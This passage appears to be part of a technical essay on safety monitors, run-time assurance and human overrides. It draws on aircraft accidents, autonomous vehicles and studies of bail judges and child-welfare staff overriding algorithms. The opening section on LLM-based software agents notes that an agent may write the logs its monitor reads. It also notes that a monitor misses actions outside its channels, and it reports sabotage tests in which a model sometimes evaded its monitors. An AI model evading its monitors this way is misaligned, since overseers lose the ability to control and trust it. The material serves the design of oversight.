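A software agent is a program, now often built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. It has no equations of motion, so each of these conditions is harder to meet.

An engineer can calculate where a car will be in a tenth of a second, but nobody can calculate the effects of an email to a stranger or a program started on someone else's server in the same way. Physical systems also change at a limited rate. Slagel and colleagues could leave the learned controller in their drone examples almost entirely unspecified because they assumed a maximum speed, which limited how much could go wrong between checks. A software agent can delete a database with one command, so its monitor has to check each command before it runs.

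The idea of a safe set is still useful if operators ask whether they could undo or contain what the agent has done. They can recover a deleted file if a copy exists elsewhere, but they can't undo the publication of a confidential one. If an agent has started a harmful program on a server its operator doesn't control, the situation is like that of the car at 5 m/s. The program may not have hurt anyone yet, but switching off the agent will no longer stop it.

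Safety filters are harder to adapt to software commands. A filter can reduce an acceleration from 1 to 0.17, but there is no slightly weaker version of a command to delete an account, and changing a single character in a command can alter its effect completely. The operator can usually only allow or block the command.

An agent's monitor may also have less trustworthy information than a car's, because the agent may write some of the logs its monitor reads, while a car's controller normally can't alter the distance sensor. OpenAI's sabotage tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a model can sometimes get past its monitors.

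Operators can still write exact rules against some dangers, such as payments above a certain sum, changes outside one folder or connections to unapproved addresses. They have no comparable rule for misleading advice or a subtle flaw in a program. The usual backup is to stop the agent, which is often safe. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems, so the operator also needs a way to restore the earlier state.

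Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles, drones and robots that contain large general-purpose models. The model would help build an explicit description of the surroundings for the planning software and the monitor to use. This description would list objects, their positions and their relationships, with estimates of uncertainty. A component would have to report "unknown" when it could not rely on its observations.

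This would give the monitor something definite to check, but perception errors could still enter the description, and Zheng and colleagues list its accuracy among the unsolved problems. Their proposal also depends on the machine's physical behaviour, which engineers can model, so it offers less help with an agent that acts only on other software.

The Robotarium may be a better guide for such agents. Its staff can run a stranger's program safely because the program acts on the laboratory only through the robots' movements, and the filter controls those. Operators can restrict a software agent in a similar way by giving it a copy of the data to work on, holding its outgoing messages for review and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. These restrictions protect them only if they have found every channel through which the agent can act, because a monitor can't block a command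 that never passes through it.

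## How much performance does an override cost?

Holding a software agent's outgoing messages for review delays the harmless ones as well as the harmful ones. Most overrides reduce performance in a similar way, because they sometimes block or change an action that would have served the operator better. The loss depends on how strict the limit is and how accurately the overriding device enforces it.

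### The price of a limit

Let J(π) be the performance of a policy π, such as its average reward, and C(π) the harm it can be expected to cause, such as accidents per year. An operator who will accept at most H units of harm wants to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ H.

Let J*(H) be the best performance any policy can achieve within the limit H. The multiplier λ is the slope dJ*/dH, which measures how much performance the operator loses for each unit they tighten the limit.

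Suppose a delivery robot travels at v metres per second and causes 0.01v² accidents a year. Its score is 10v − v², because speed gets more parcels delivered but also uses energy and damages some of them. With no limit on accidents, the best speed is 5 m/s. A limit of H accidents a year allows speeds up to 10√H. For limits below 0.25, the best score is therefore 100√H − 100H, and the multiplier is 50/√H − 100.

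| Accidents allowed per year | Best speed (m/s) | Score | Multiplier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.36 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 4 | 24 | 25 |
| 0.09 | 3 | 21 | 67 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 16 | 150 |

A limit of 0.36 accidents a year doesn't reduce performance, because the best policy without a limit causes only 0.25. Auto GCAS similarly has almost no effect on performance for alert pilots, who normally pull up before it would act. Once a limit starts to change the policy, each further reduction in harm tends to reduce performance more. The robot loses 3 points when its limit drops from 0.16 to 0.09 and another 5 when it drops from 0.09 to 0.04, even though the second step prevents fewer accidents.

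These figures assume that the robot chooses the best policy for the limit. Performance can fall further if the policy doesn't account for the override. Suppose the robot can reach a customer by a 600-metre road at 5 m/s, which takes 120 seconds, or through a 390-metre alley at 3 m/s, which takes 130. It learns to take the road. If the operator then caps its speed at 3 m/s, the road takes 200 seconds. A robot trained with the cap would use the alley and lose 10 seconds, but this one stays on the road and loses 80. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that adding a protective device after training doesn't guarantee the best reward available within the limit.

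### Caution that the machine does not need

Engineers can also lose performance by assuming that a machine is less capable than it is. In the previous section, halving the braking assumed for a car 8 metres from a wall lowered its permitted speed by 29 percent, from 4 to about 2.83 m/s, even though the car itself had not changed. To keep its speed at 4 m/s, it would need 16 metres of clear road instead of 8.

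Permitted speed varies with the square root of the assumed braking, so small margins reduce it fairly little. Assuming 80 percent of the real braking lowers the permitted speed by 11 percent, while assuming a quarter halves it. Separate margins also add up. If engineers assume half the real braking and also allow for a distance sensor that reads a metre too high, the limit falls to 2.65 m/s.

This caution prevents a collision only when the car brakes less well than usual, for example on a wet road, but it reduces performance on every trip, including the dry ones. A car that could measure its grip on the road would need the lower limit only on wet roads.

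### Does run-time assurance avoid the trade-off?

Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance lets a designer "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". They argue that engineers can build the main controller for performance alone and leave safety to a separate device. This fairly describes the design work, because engineers don't have to make the learned controller cautious.

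The trade-off still exists when the system is running. The device has to intervene when the learned controller is about to leave the states from which the backup can recover. Engineers seldom know exactly which states those are, so they certify a smaller region they can prove safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, argue that the tightness of this region limits the learned controller's freedom. Certifying too large a region makes the system unsafe, while certifying too small a one lowers performance because the backup takes over early. Hobbs and colleagues themselves recommend making the safe set as large as possible, which suggests that its size affects performance.

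Even an exact region can be too restrictive. Miller and colleagues give an example with two safe states and one dangerous one, in which the learned controller moves back and forth between the safe states forever. The backup can stay in the first safe state, but from the second it goes straight into the dangerous one. A monitor that allows only states from which the backup can recover will therefore never let the learned controller leave the first state. If the learned controller earns 1 point for each step it is in charge, with a discount factor of 0.995, it could earn 200 points in total, but under this monitor it earns none.

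A car at a railway crossing could face the same problem. If the backup can only brake, it might stop the car on the tracks, so the monitor has to keep the car off the crossing even if the learned controller would drive straight across every time. Engineers would have to know that the learned controller will keep going before they could let the monitor allow the crossing, but run-time assurance is attractive because its guarantee holds whatever that controller does. They can recover the lost performance only by learning more about the controller or by building a backup that can also finish crossing.

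### Intervening less often

Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to switch between an experimental controller and a backup. The network received a reward for each step the experimental controller was in charge and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. They set the penalty to r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where r is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps in a run. For their cruise-control task, with γ = 0.995 and n = 150, the penalty is about 424r. Even after discounting over 150 steps, the penalty cancels the most the network could earn, so a policy that breaks the rule can never score better than a safe one.

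They compared this network with a standard method that predicts which states the experimental controller could reach and switches to the backup if any is unsafe. The table gives the share of time each method left the experimental controller in charge, averaged over 100 simulated runs per task.

| Task | Standard method | Trained network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cruise control behind another car | 19.5% | 65.3% |
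| Following a turning vehicle | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Following a turning vehicle past an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four vehicles following a leader in formation | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither method broke a safety rule in these runs, though 100 runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent. The trained network also decided faster, taking about 6 milliseconds per decision in the formation task, compared with 876 for the standard method. But it intervened more than the standard method in two of the five tasks, and Miller and colleagues conclude that training had found a safe policy but not the best one. Their mathematical guarantee applies only to the best policy, so engineers would still have to verify a trained network.

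Using the experimental controller more doesn't necessarily improve performance. When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the network for keeping the car in a target zone behind the leader, it used the experimental controller only 5.6 percent of the time. That controller always accelerated or braked as hard as it could, while the backup adjusted its acceleration smoothly, so the backup may have been better at keeping the car in the zone.

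Engineers can also train the learned controller to need fewer interventions. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) kept the learned controller running in the background while the backup controlled the machine. At each step, the learned controller output an action, and a simulator calculated where that action would have led. Training then penalised the learned controller for any action that would have triggered a takeover, without the machine having to carry it out.

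The researchers tried this with a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456, which gave the learned controller about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the controller without a backup from the same 1,000 starting positions as before. Runs with an action that would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Ordinary training helped less, even with three million further steps, because it didn't concentrate on the situations that had caused trouble. But the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these figures don't show how the rover would do in unfamiliar surroundings.

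Phan and colleagues got an even larger improvement with a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The backup could only switch off the insulin pump, since insulin can't be removed once it has been given. In all 1,000 test runs before retraining, the controller took an action that the backup couldn't have recovered from. After 61 updates, it took no such action in any run, and its average total reward had risen from 824 to 2,402. However, the researchers had deliberately under-trained the original controller. Each test also ended at the first unrecoverable action, so the retrained controller had more time to collect rewards, with runs averaging 500 steps compared with 217 before. Reward per step rose from 3.8 to 4.8, or about 27 percent.

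Some needless interventions happen because the backup has less information than the learned system. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) considers a self-driving car whose safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric method. This layer can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for one that isn't in the way. Safety standards normally forbid such a layer from using the output of an unverified network, but *Synergistic Simplex* lets it use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next one.

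In a simulated test with an obstacle in the next lane, the car completed 1 of 10 runs with the original safety layer and 7 of 10 with a new version that used lane information. With no safety layer, it completed all 10, but it crashed in every run of another test, where the obstacle was in its own lane. Completed runs averaged about 15 seconds with the new version, compared with 10.5 seconds with no safety layer.

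In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the safety layer alert the planning software to an obstacle it had missed, so that the planner could propose another route before the safety layer stopped the car. The car completed the 29 of 39 runs in which the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop.

Bansal and colleagues prove that adding lane information preserves the original guarantee, but only if the lane estimate is correct, the sensors work and the obstacles don't move. If the network gets the lane wrong and also misses the obstacle, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone makes the car fail, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle makes it fail without a safety layer, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chance of failure is f₁ with the original safety layer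 and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one. They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on these three probabilities. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the chance of failure rises from 10 to about 50 percent, compared with 91 percent for a car with no safety layer.

Jäger and colleagues reduced interventions by using two backup controllers for a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. One backup drove slowly and could recover from more states, while the other drove faster and usually recovered sooner. The learned controller could continue as long as either backup could bring the robot back. In 1,000 simulated runs with a deliberate steering fault, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from its path when a backup took over, compared with 0.406 metres with only the slow backup and 0.392 metres with only the fast one. Using both therefore let the robot stray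 about 8 to 12 percent farther before a backup took over.

The gain was harder to keep on a real robot. In simulation, the monitor had to look only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead to keep the robot within the one-metre limit, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same setting, the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres because the model left out effects such as wheel slip. Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit with either backup alone, but with both available it exceeded the limit three times, reaching 1.11 metres. Only looking 15 steps ahead worked in every configuration, and the robot then strayed at most 0.69 metres, leaving almost a third of the permitted distance unused.

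For a later test on an urban track, Jäger and colleagues used a 12-step horizon and a neural network trained on human driving as the main controller. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the backups took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. This suggests a well-trained controller may seldom need correcting on a familiar kind of route, though three runs are too few to show how often it would.

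### Dogfights under training rules

In air combat, safety rules have prohibited tactics that a learned agent used successfully, but the public evidence doesn't show how much this reduced performance.

In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the competition as a feasibility study for a larger DARPA programme, with eight companies invited to build agents for simulated dogfights. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid because the aircraft can easily collide. The agent could lose a round by colliding in the simulator, but nobody could be killed.

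The agent's success suggests that the rules would have had a multiplier above zero in that simulator, but the 5–0 score doesn't show how large. The human pilot had trained under the rules and may have had little practice against such attacks, so part of the agent's advantage may have come from surprise. An agent trained to follow the rules might also have won 5–0.

DARPA later put learned agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA, in 2022 and 2023. The agents had to follow the training rules, and safety pilots on board could take over. DARPA said that in dogfights against a crewed F-16, the agents followed the rules and the safety pilots didn't need to intervene, but it didn't disclose who won.

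Even the results of these dogfights would have been weak evidence about real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The teams also had to use a fixed task, training method and set of observations and actions, which may have restricted the agents' strategies independently of the safety rules.

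Engineers have since tested a safety filter on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter completed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. This is good evidence that a filter can enforce limits on a fast jet. But a human pilot was flying, and a learned agent might push against the limits more often and so lose more performance.

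To measure how much the training rules reduce performance, researchers would need to test agents trained with and without them against the same opponents. The 2020 and 2023 dogfights don't allow this comparison because the agents, opponents and conditions all differed. Flying an agent trained without the rules against a crewed aircraft would risk the collisions the rules are meant to prevent, so researchers would have to run at least part of the comparison in a simulator.

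## When does overriding make things worse?

An override can lower a system's performance, and it can also cause an accident that the system would have avoided if people had left it alone. Run-time assurance guards against this by switching to a verified backup only from states in which the backup can take over safely. Most overrides in use have no such check, and some of the best evidence about how they fail comes from accident investigations.

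### Handing control to someone who isn't ready

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, found no fault in the engines, and the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The captain was resting, so two copilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand.

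It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect, since acting on a false airspeed can endanger an aircraft. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The flight controls had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, but they still held the aircraft almost level. The pilot only needed to correct the aircraft's roll gently.

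Instead, the copilot who was flying moved the stick almost all the way from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed, and left its safe flying range in less than a minute. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

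The cockpit displays made the situation harder to understand. The flight computers had detected the airspeed problem, but they displayed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The stall warning was also misleading. It depended on measurements of the wings' angle to the air, which the computers rejected whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. As a result, the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the measurements valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot seems to have reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

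Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but neither had practised this, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet and had expected the warning. BEA noted similar behaviour in other crews, who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and not applied the official procedure. Some had dismissed the stall warning as false. Those flights stayed close to their intended paths, which made the risk look smaller than it was. The investigators concluded that the industry's safety model relied on a crew first steadying the aircraft and then diagnosing the fault, although a bad enough surprise could leave them unable to do either.

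Bainbridge, a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the crash. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may no longer be an expert. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

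Watching a machine is poor preparation for overriding it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. If a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than people do, a person also has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

The copilots in the Air France crash had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may have lacked the skill from the start rather than lost it. Bainbridge foresaw this problem too, reporting concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

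Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time operators have to respond to a failure. If they have only seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. Auto GCAS follows this principle by taking over when a pilot no longer has time to act. For somewhat slower failures, operators can rehearse a first response on a realistic simulator until they can do it without thinking, which gives them time to work out what is wrong. They can also keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training also has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

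### Overruling a machine that is right

A trained crew with working instruments can still make things worse by rejecting a correct command. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which warns of nearby traffic and then, if a collision threatens, issues a command to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate their first commands so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

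BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---:|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin descending |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
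| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Following the controller was an understandable decision, because the crew had been discussing the other aircraft for well over a minute, the controller's instruction had come first, and he soon repeated it.

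But the controller had less information than TCAS. His radar picture was up to 12 seconds old. He told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left, and he gave its old altitude. He also didn't know that TCAS had issued any commands, because the equipment did not send them to the ground. He was alone at two workstations, handling another aircraft's approach with the main telephone system out of order. Maintenance work had also disabled a visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision.

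The controller's instruction came too late to comply with the separation rules, but BFU judges that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. The collision could also have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS. Instead, one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS. The Boeing's crew then correctly followed the TCAS command to descend faster, which reduced the vertical gap. TCAS could reverse its commands, but one condition was that the aircraft had already swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet. Two aircraft descending together did not meet the conditions.

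The rules had made this conflict possible. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, and international guidance left pilots free to use their best judgement. BFU argues that the system's design requires crews to follow a TCAS command at once and then tell the controller. Pilots might occasionally see a danger that TCAS misses, but they generally have no better information on which to overrule it. The system also relies on the two crews moving in opposite directions, so it can't work if either is free to choose.

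At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators had much more time but still overrode an automatic safety system that was responding correctly. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators saw a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and wrongly concluded that the whole circuit was too full. They throttled the pumps, and part of the reactor's core melted. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and the extra time helped little while the operators misunderstood what was happening.

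### An automatic override with a faulty sensor

Automatic overrides can misjudge a situation in the same way. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

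The redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never too strongly for the pilots to counteract by pulling on the control column. The first change makes a false activation less likely, and the other two limit the harm if one happens.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the redesigned MCAS shuts off when they differ. That is sensible because pilots can fly a 737 MAX without it. Where a system's protection is essential, engineers might add a third sensor and rely on the majority, but a single cause can still affect all three. The Air France A330 had three sources of airspeed and lost all of them within the same minute.

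### Going back to a version that no longer fits

When new software misbehaves, operators often restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. On 27 July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital began a staged installation of new software for handling customers' orders, but it missed one of its eight servers. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on an obsolete trading function. The missed server still contained that function, so when orders with the marker arrived on 1 August, the server began sending unwanted trades to the market.

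Staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The marked orders kept arriving and now set off the obsolete function on all eight servers. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The old software had been harmless as long as nobody sent it orders with that marker, but the rollback restored it while those orders were still arriving. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped further trades even if nobody knew the cause, although Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought and sold.

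### Waiting for a person to confirm

Requiring a person's approval, even for small uncertainties, can also cause serious delays when many machines request it at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars held up traffic while they stood in the road waiting for a reply.

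This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, they keep up. At 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. The last car will wait seven and a half minutes, even if its request takes only 30 seconds to answer.

The company therefore learns little from an ordinary day about how many staff it needs when every car meets the same problem. It could let cars proceed without confirmation in more situations, or have them pull over before requesting it so that they don't block the road while they wait. The first option reduces requests but also removes a check on the cars' mistakes.

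### Intervening too early

An operator can also do harm by acting before a system has settled. Walker and colleagues studied this in swarms of robots that coordinate through simple local rules. In 2012 they introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while before giving it a new command.

Suppose nine robots stand in a line, 10 metres apart, and start moving towards the middle one at 1 metre per second. The operator can contact only the middle robot, which can pass a message to any robot within 10 metres. If the operator immediately orders the group to a new site, only the middle robot and its two neighbours receive the order. Those three leave, and the group is split because the other six still gather where the middle robot had been. If the operator instead waits 30 seconds, the outermost robots will have come within 10 metres of the middle one,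 and the order will reach all nine.

Walker and colleagues tested the idea with people guiding a simulated swarm through a foraging task. Because of communication delays, the operators saw old information and their commands took effect late. Successful operators used waiting in different ways, and a display that predicted the swarm's movements reduced the harm done by the delay. This suggests that operators can learn when to hold back, particularly if they can see where the system is heading, but we can't tell from a foraging task how long to wait in other systems.

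Waiting is wrong if the system is heading for danger. To tell an unfinished manoeuvre from a failing one, the operator needs to know roughly how the system behaves as it settles and how long settling should take. With an emergent strategy, nobody may know this yet. A cooling controller that lets a building warm up in the afternoon may be about to fail, or it may be using cold that it stored at midday.

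### What a safe override requires

As in run-time assurance, an override needs a fallback that can recover from the system's current state, not just from normal operation. The BEA thinks it was probably too late for any pilot to save the aircraft by the time the Air France captain reached the cockpit.

There must also be enough time, which engineers can write as

t_notice + t_decide + t_act + t_effect < t_left.

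The terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, choose a response, carry it out and let it take effect. At Überlingen, t_left was 36 seconds when TCAS issued its first commands. The designers of TCAS expected pilots to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, which pilots can do only if they have decided in advance how to respond. Checking with the controller first would have used up much of the time the manoeuvre needed. If the inequality fails, operators have to shorten the decision by rehearsing it, automate it, or intervene earlier and accept more false alarms.

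Whoever takes over also needs reliable information, ideally from a source that the original fault can't affect. An operator given the same readings that misled the machine is in no better position than the machine was. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it.

Finally, everyone must know in advance who has authority. It should generally go to whichever person or device has better information about the danger. At Überlingen, that was TCAS. But clear authority makes bad information more dangerous. The original MCAS, for example, had great power over the aircraft's nose but relied on a single sensor. Operators therefore can't make up for a missing condition by strengthening another.

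If an override doesn't meet these conditions, a smaller intervention may still be safe. An operator can slow a machine down, stop it from starting anything new, or hold it steady while someone investigates, which would have helped the Air France crew.

These conditions come from accidents, and investigators seldom write long reports about overrides that worked. The accidents show how overrides can cause harm but not how often they do, so they don't justify leaving machines alone in general.

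Most of the machines involved were also programmed rather than learned. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS and MCAS, and Knight's staff could in principle have read the obsolete function. Waymo's cars rely partly on learned components, but their difficulty came from a shortage of people to answer their queries. The lessons about time, practice, sensors and authority also apply to learned controllers because they concern the handover, not how the policy was produced.

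Fallbacks may be harder to provide for learned controllers. An emergent strategy can take a system into states that the old rules never produced, so the fact that those rules worked well for years is weak evidence that they can take over from there. Going back to an earlier version of a network raises a similar problem if equipment or demand has changed since that version was trained.

The rule that BFU proposes for TCAS, that pilots obey it without discussion, carries over least well to learned controllers. The rule is defensible when engineers know the machine's logic and have checked the manoeuvres it can command. Operators don't have those reasons to obey an unverified learned controller, but they may have just as little time to decide whether it is wrong.

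## Do people override machines well?

Everyday decisions provide better evidence than accidents about how often people are right to overrule a machine, because researchers can collect thousands of cases in which someone accepted or rejected a recommendation. Most of the machines in these studies only predict an outcome, such as whether a defendant will appear in court, so they don't have emergent strategies as a cooling controller does. But the people overseeing them still have to choose between their own judgement and a recommendation that may well be better.

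People can err in two directions. Automation bias means following a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best predictor makes many mistakes.

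### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimising misconduct before trial, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

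Strict judges usually see less misconduct than lenient ones because they jail more defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Within each shift, cases reached the judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent and estimated that 14.7 percent of all defendants would then commit misconduct. They repeated this for groups with different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done on its own.

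At the same release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

These figures depend on the extrapolation and on the assumption that the judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated differently or counted only particular kinds of misconduct, such as new violent offences, so it is unlikely that the judges were just pursuing a different goal.

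### What the better judges knew

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in their use of private information, meaning information that a person has and the machine does not. The judges' reports contained details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges and notes from a court officer.

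To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a program that predicted the judges' decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so something outside that information must have been improving their decisions. The other judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests the extra information mostly added noise. These judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges attached more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

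A little arithmetic shows why private information has to be good to be useful. Suppose a program makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 85 right, and an overseer reverses 18 of them, the same share as the bail judges. If e of those 18 were errors, the number of correct decisions becomes

85 + e − (18 − e) = 67 + 2e.

An overseer who reversed 18 of the program's 100 decisions at random would catch about three of its 15 errors and end up with roughly 73 correct decisions. To break even, the overseer would have to catch nine errors. If the program got 95 decisions right, reversing 18 would leave fewer correct decisions even if the overseer caught all five errors. As a machine improves, its overseers therefore have to override it less often or be much better at choosing when.

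Firms often let managers override data-driven tools because the managers may know something the tools don't. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied such overrides at a car parts retailer. The merchants' overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Private information also helps to explain this difference. A tool has little sales history to learn from at that stage, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

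### A faulty risk score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of the bail judges. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the tool wrong inputs, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the glitch to study whether staff had noticed the wrong scores.

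Staff often compensated for errors in the displayed score, particularly when it was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The results supported this choice, as social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, but in only 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range.

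Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases flagged by mistake, which is lower than the 66 percent for all flagged cases but still more than half. Overestimates below the highest scores had no clear effect on their decisions.

"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the score the same model would have produced with correct inputs. The study therefore shows that people can catch a calculation error, not that they can improve on a model that is working properly. The staff also had unusually good conditions for catching errors, because they heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start with the tool will be as good at spotting its mistakes, a worry Bainbridge had raised about industrial plants decades earlier.

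### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

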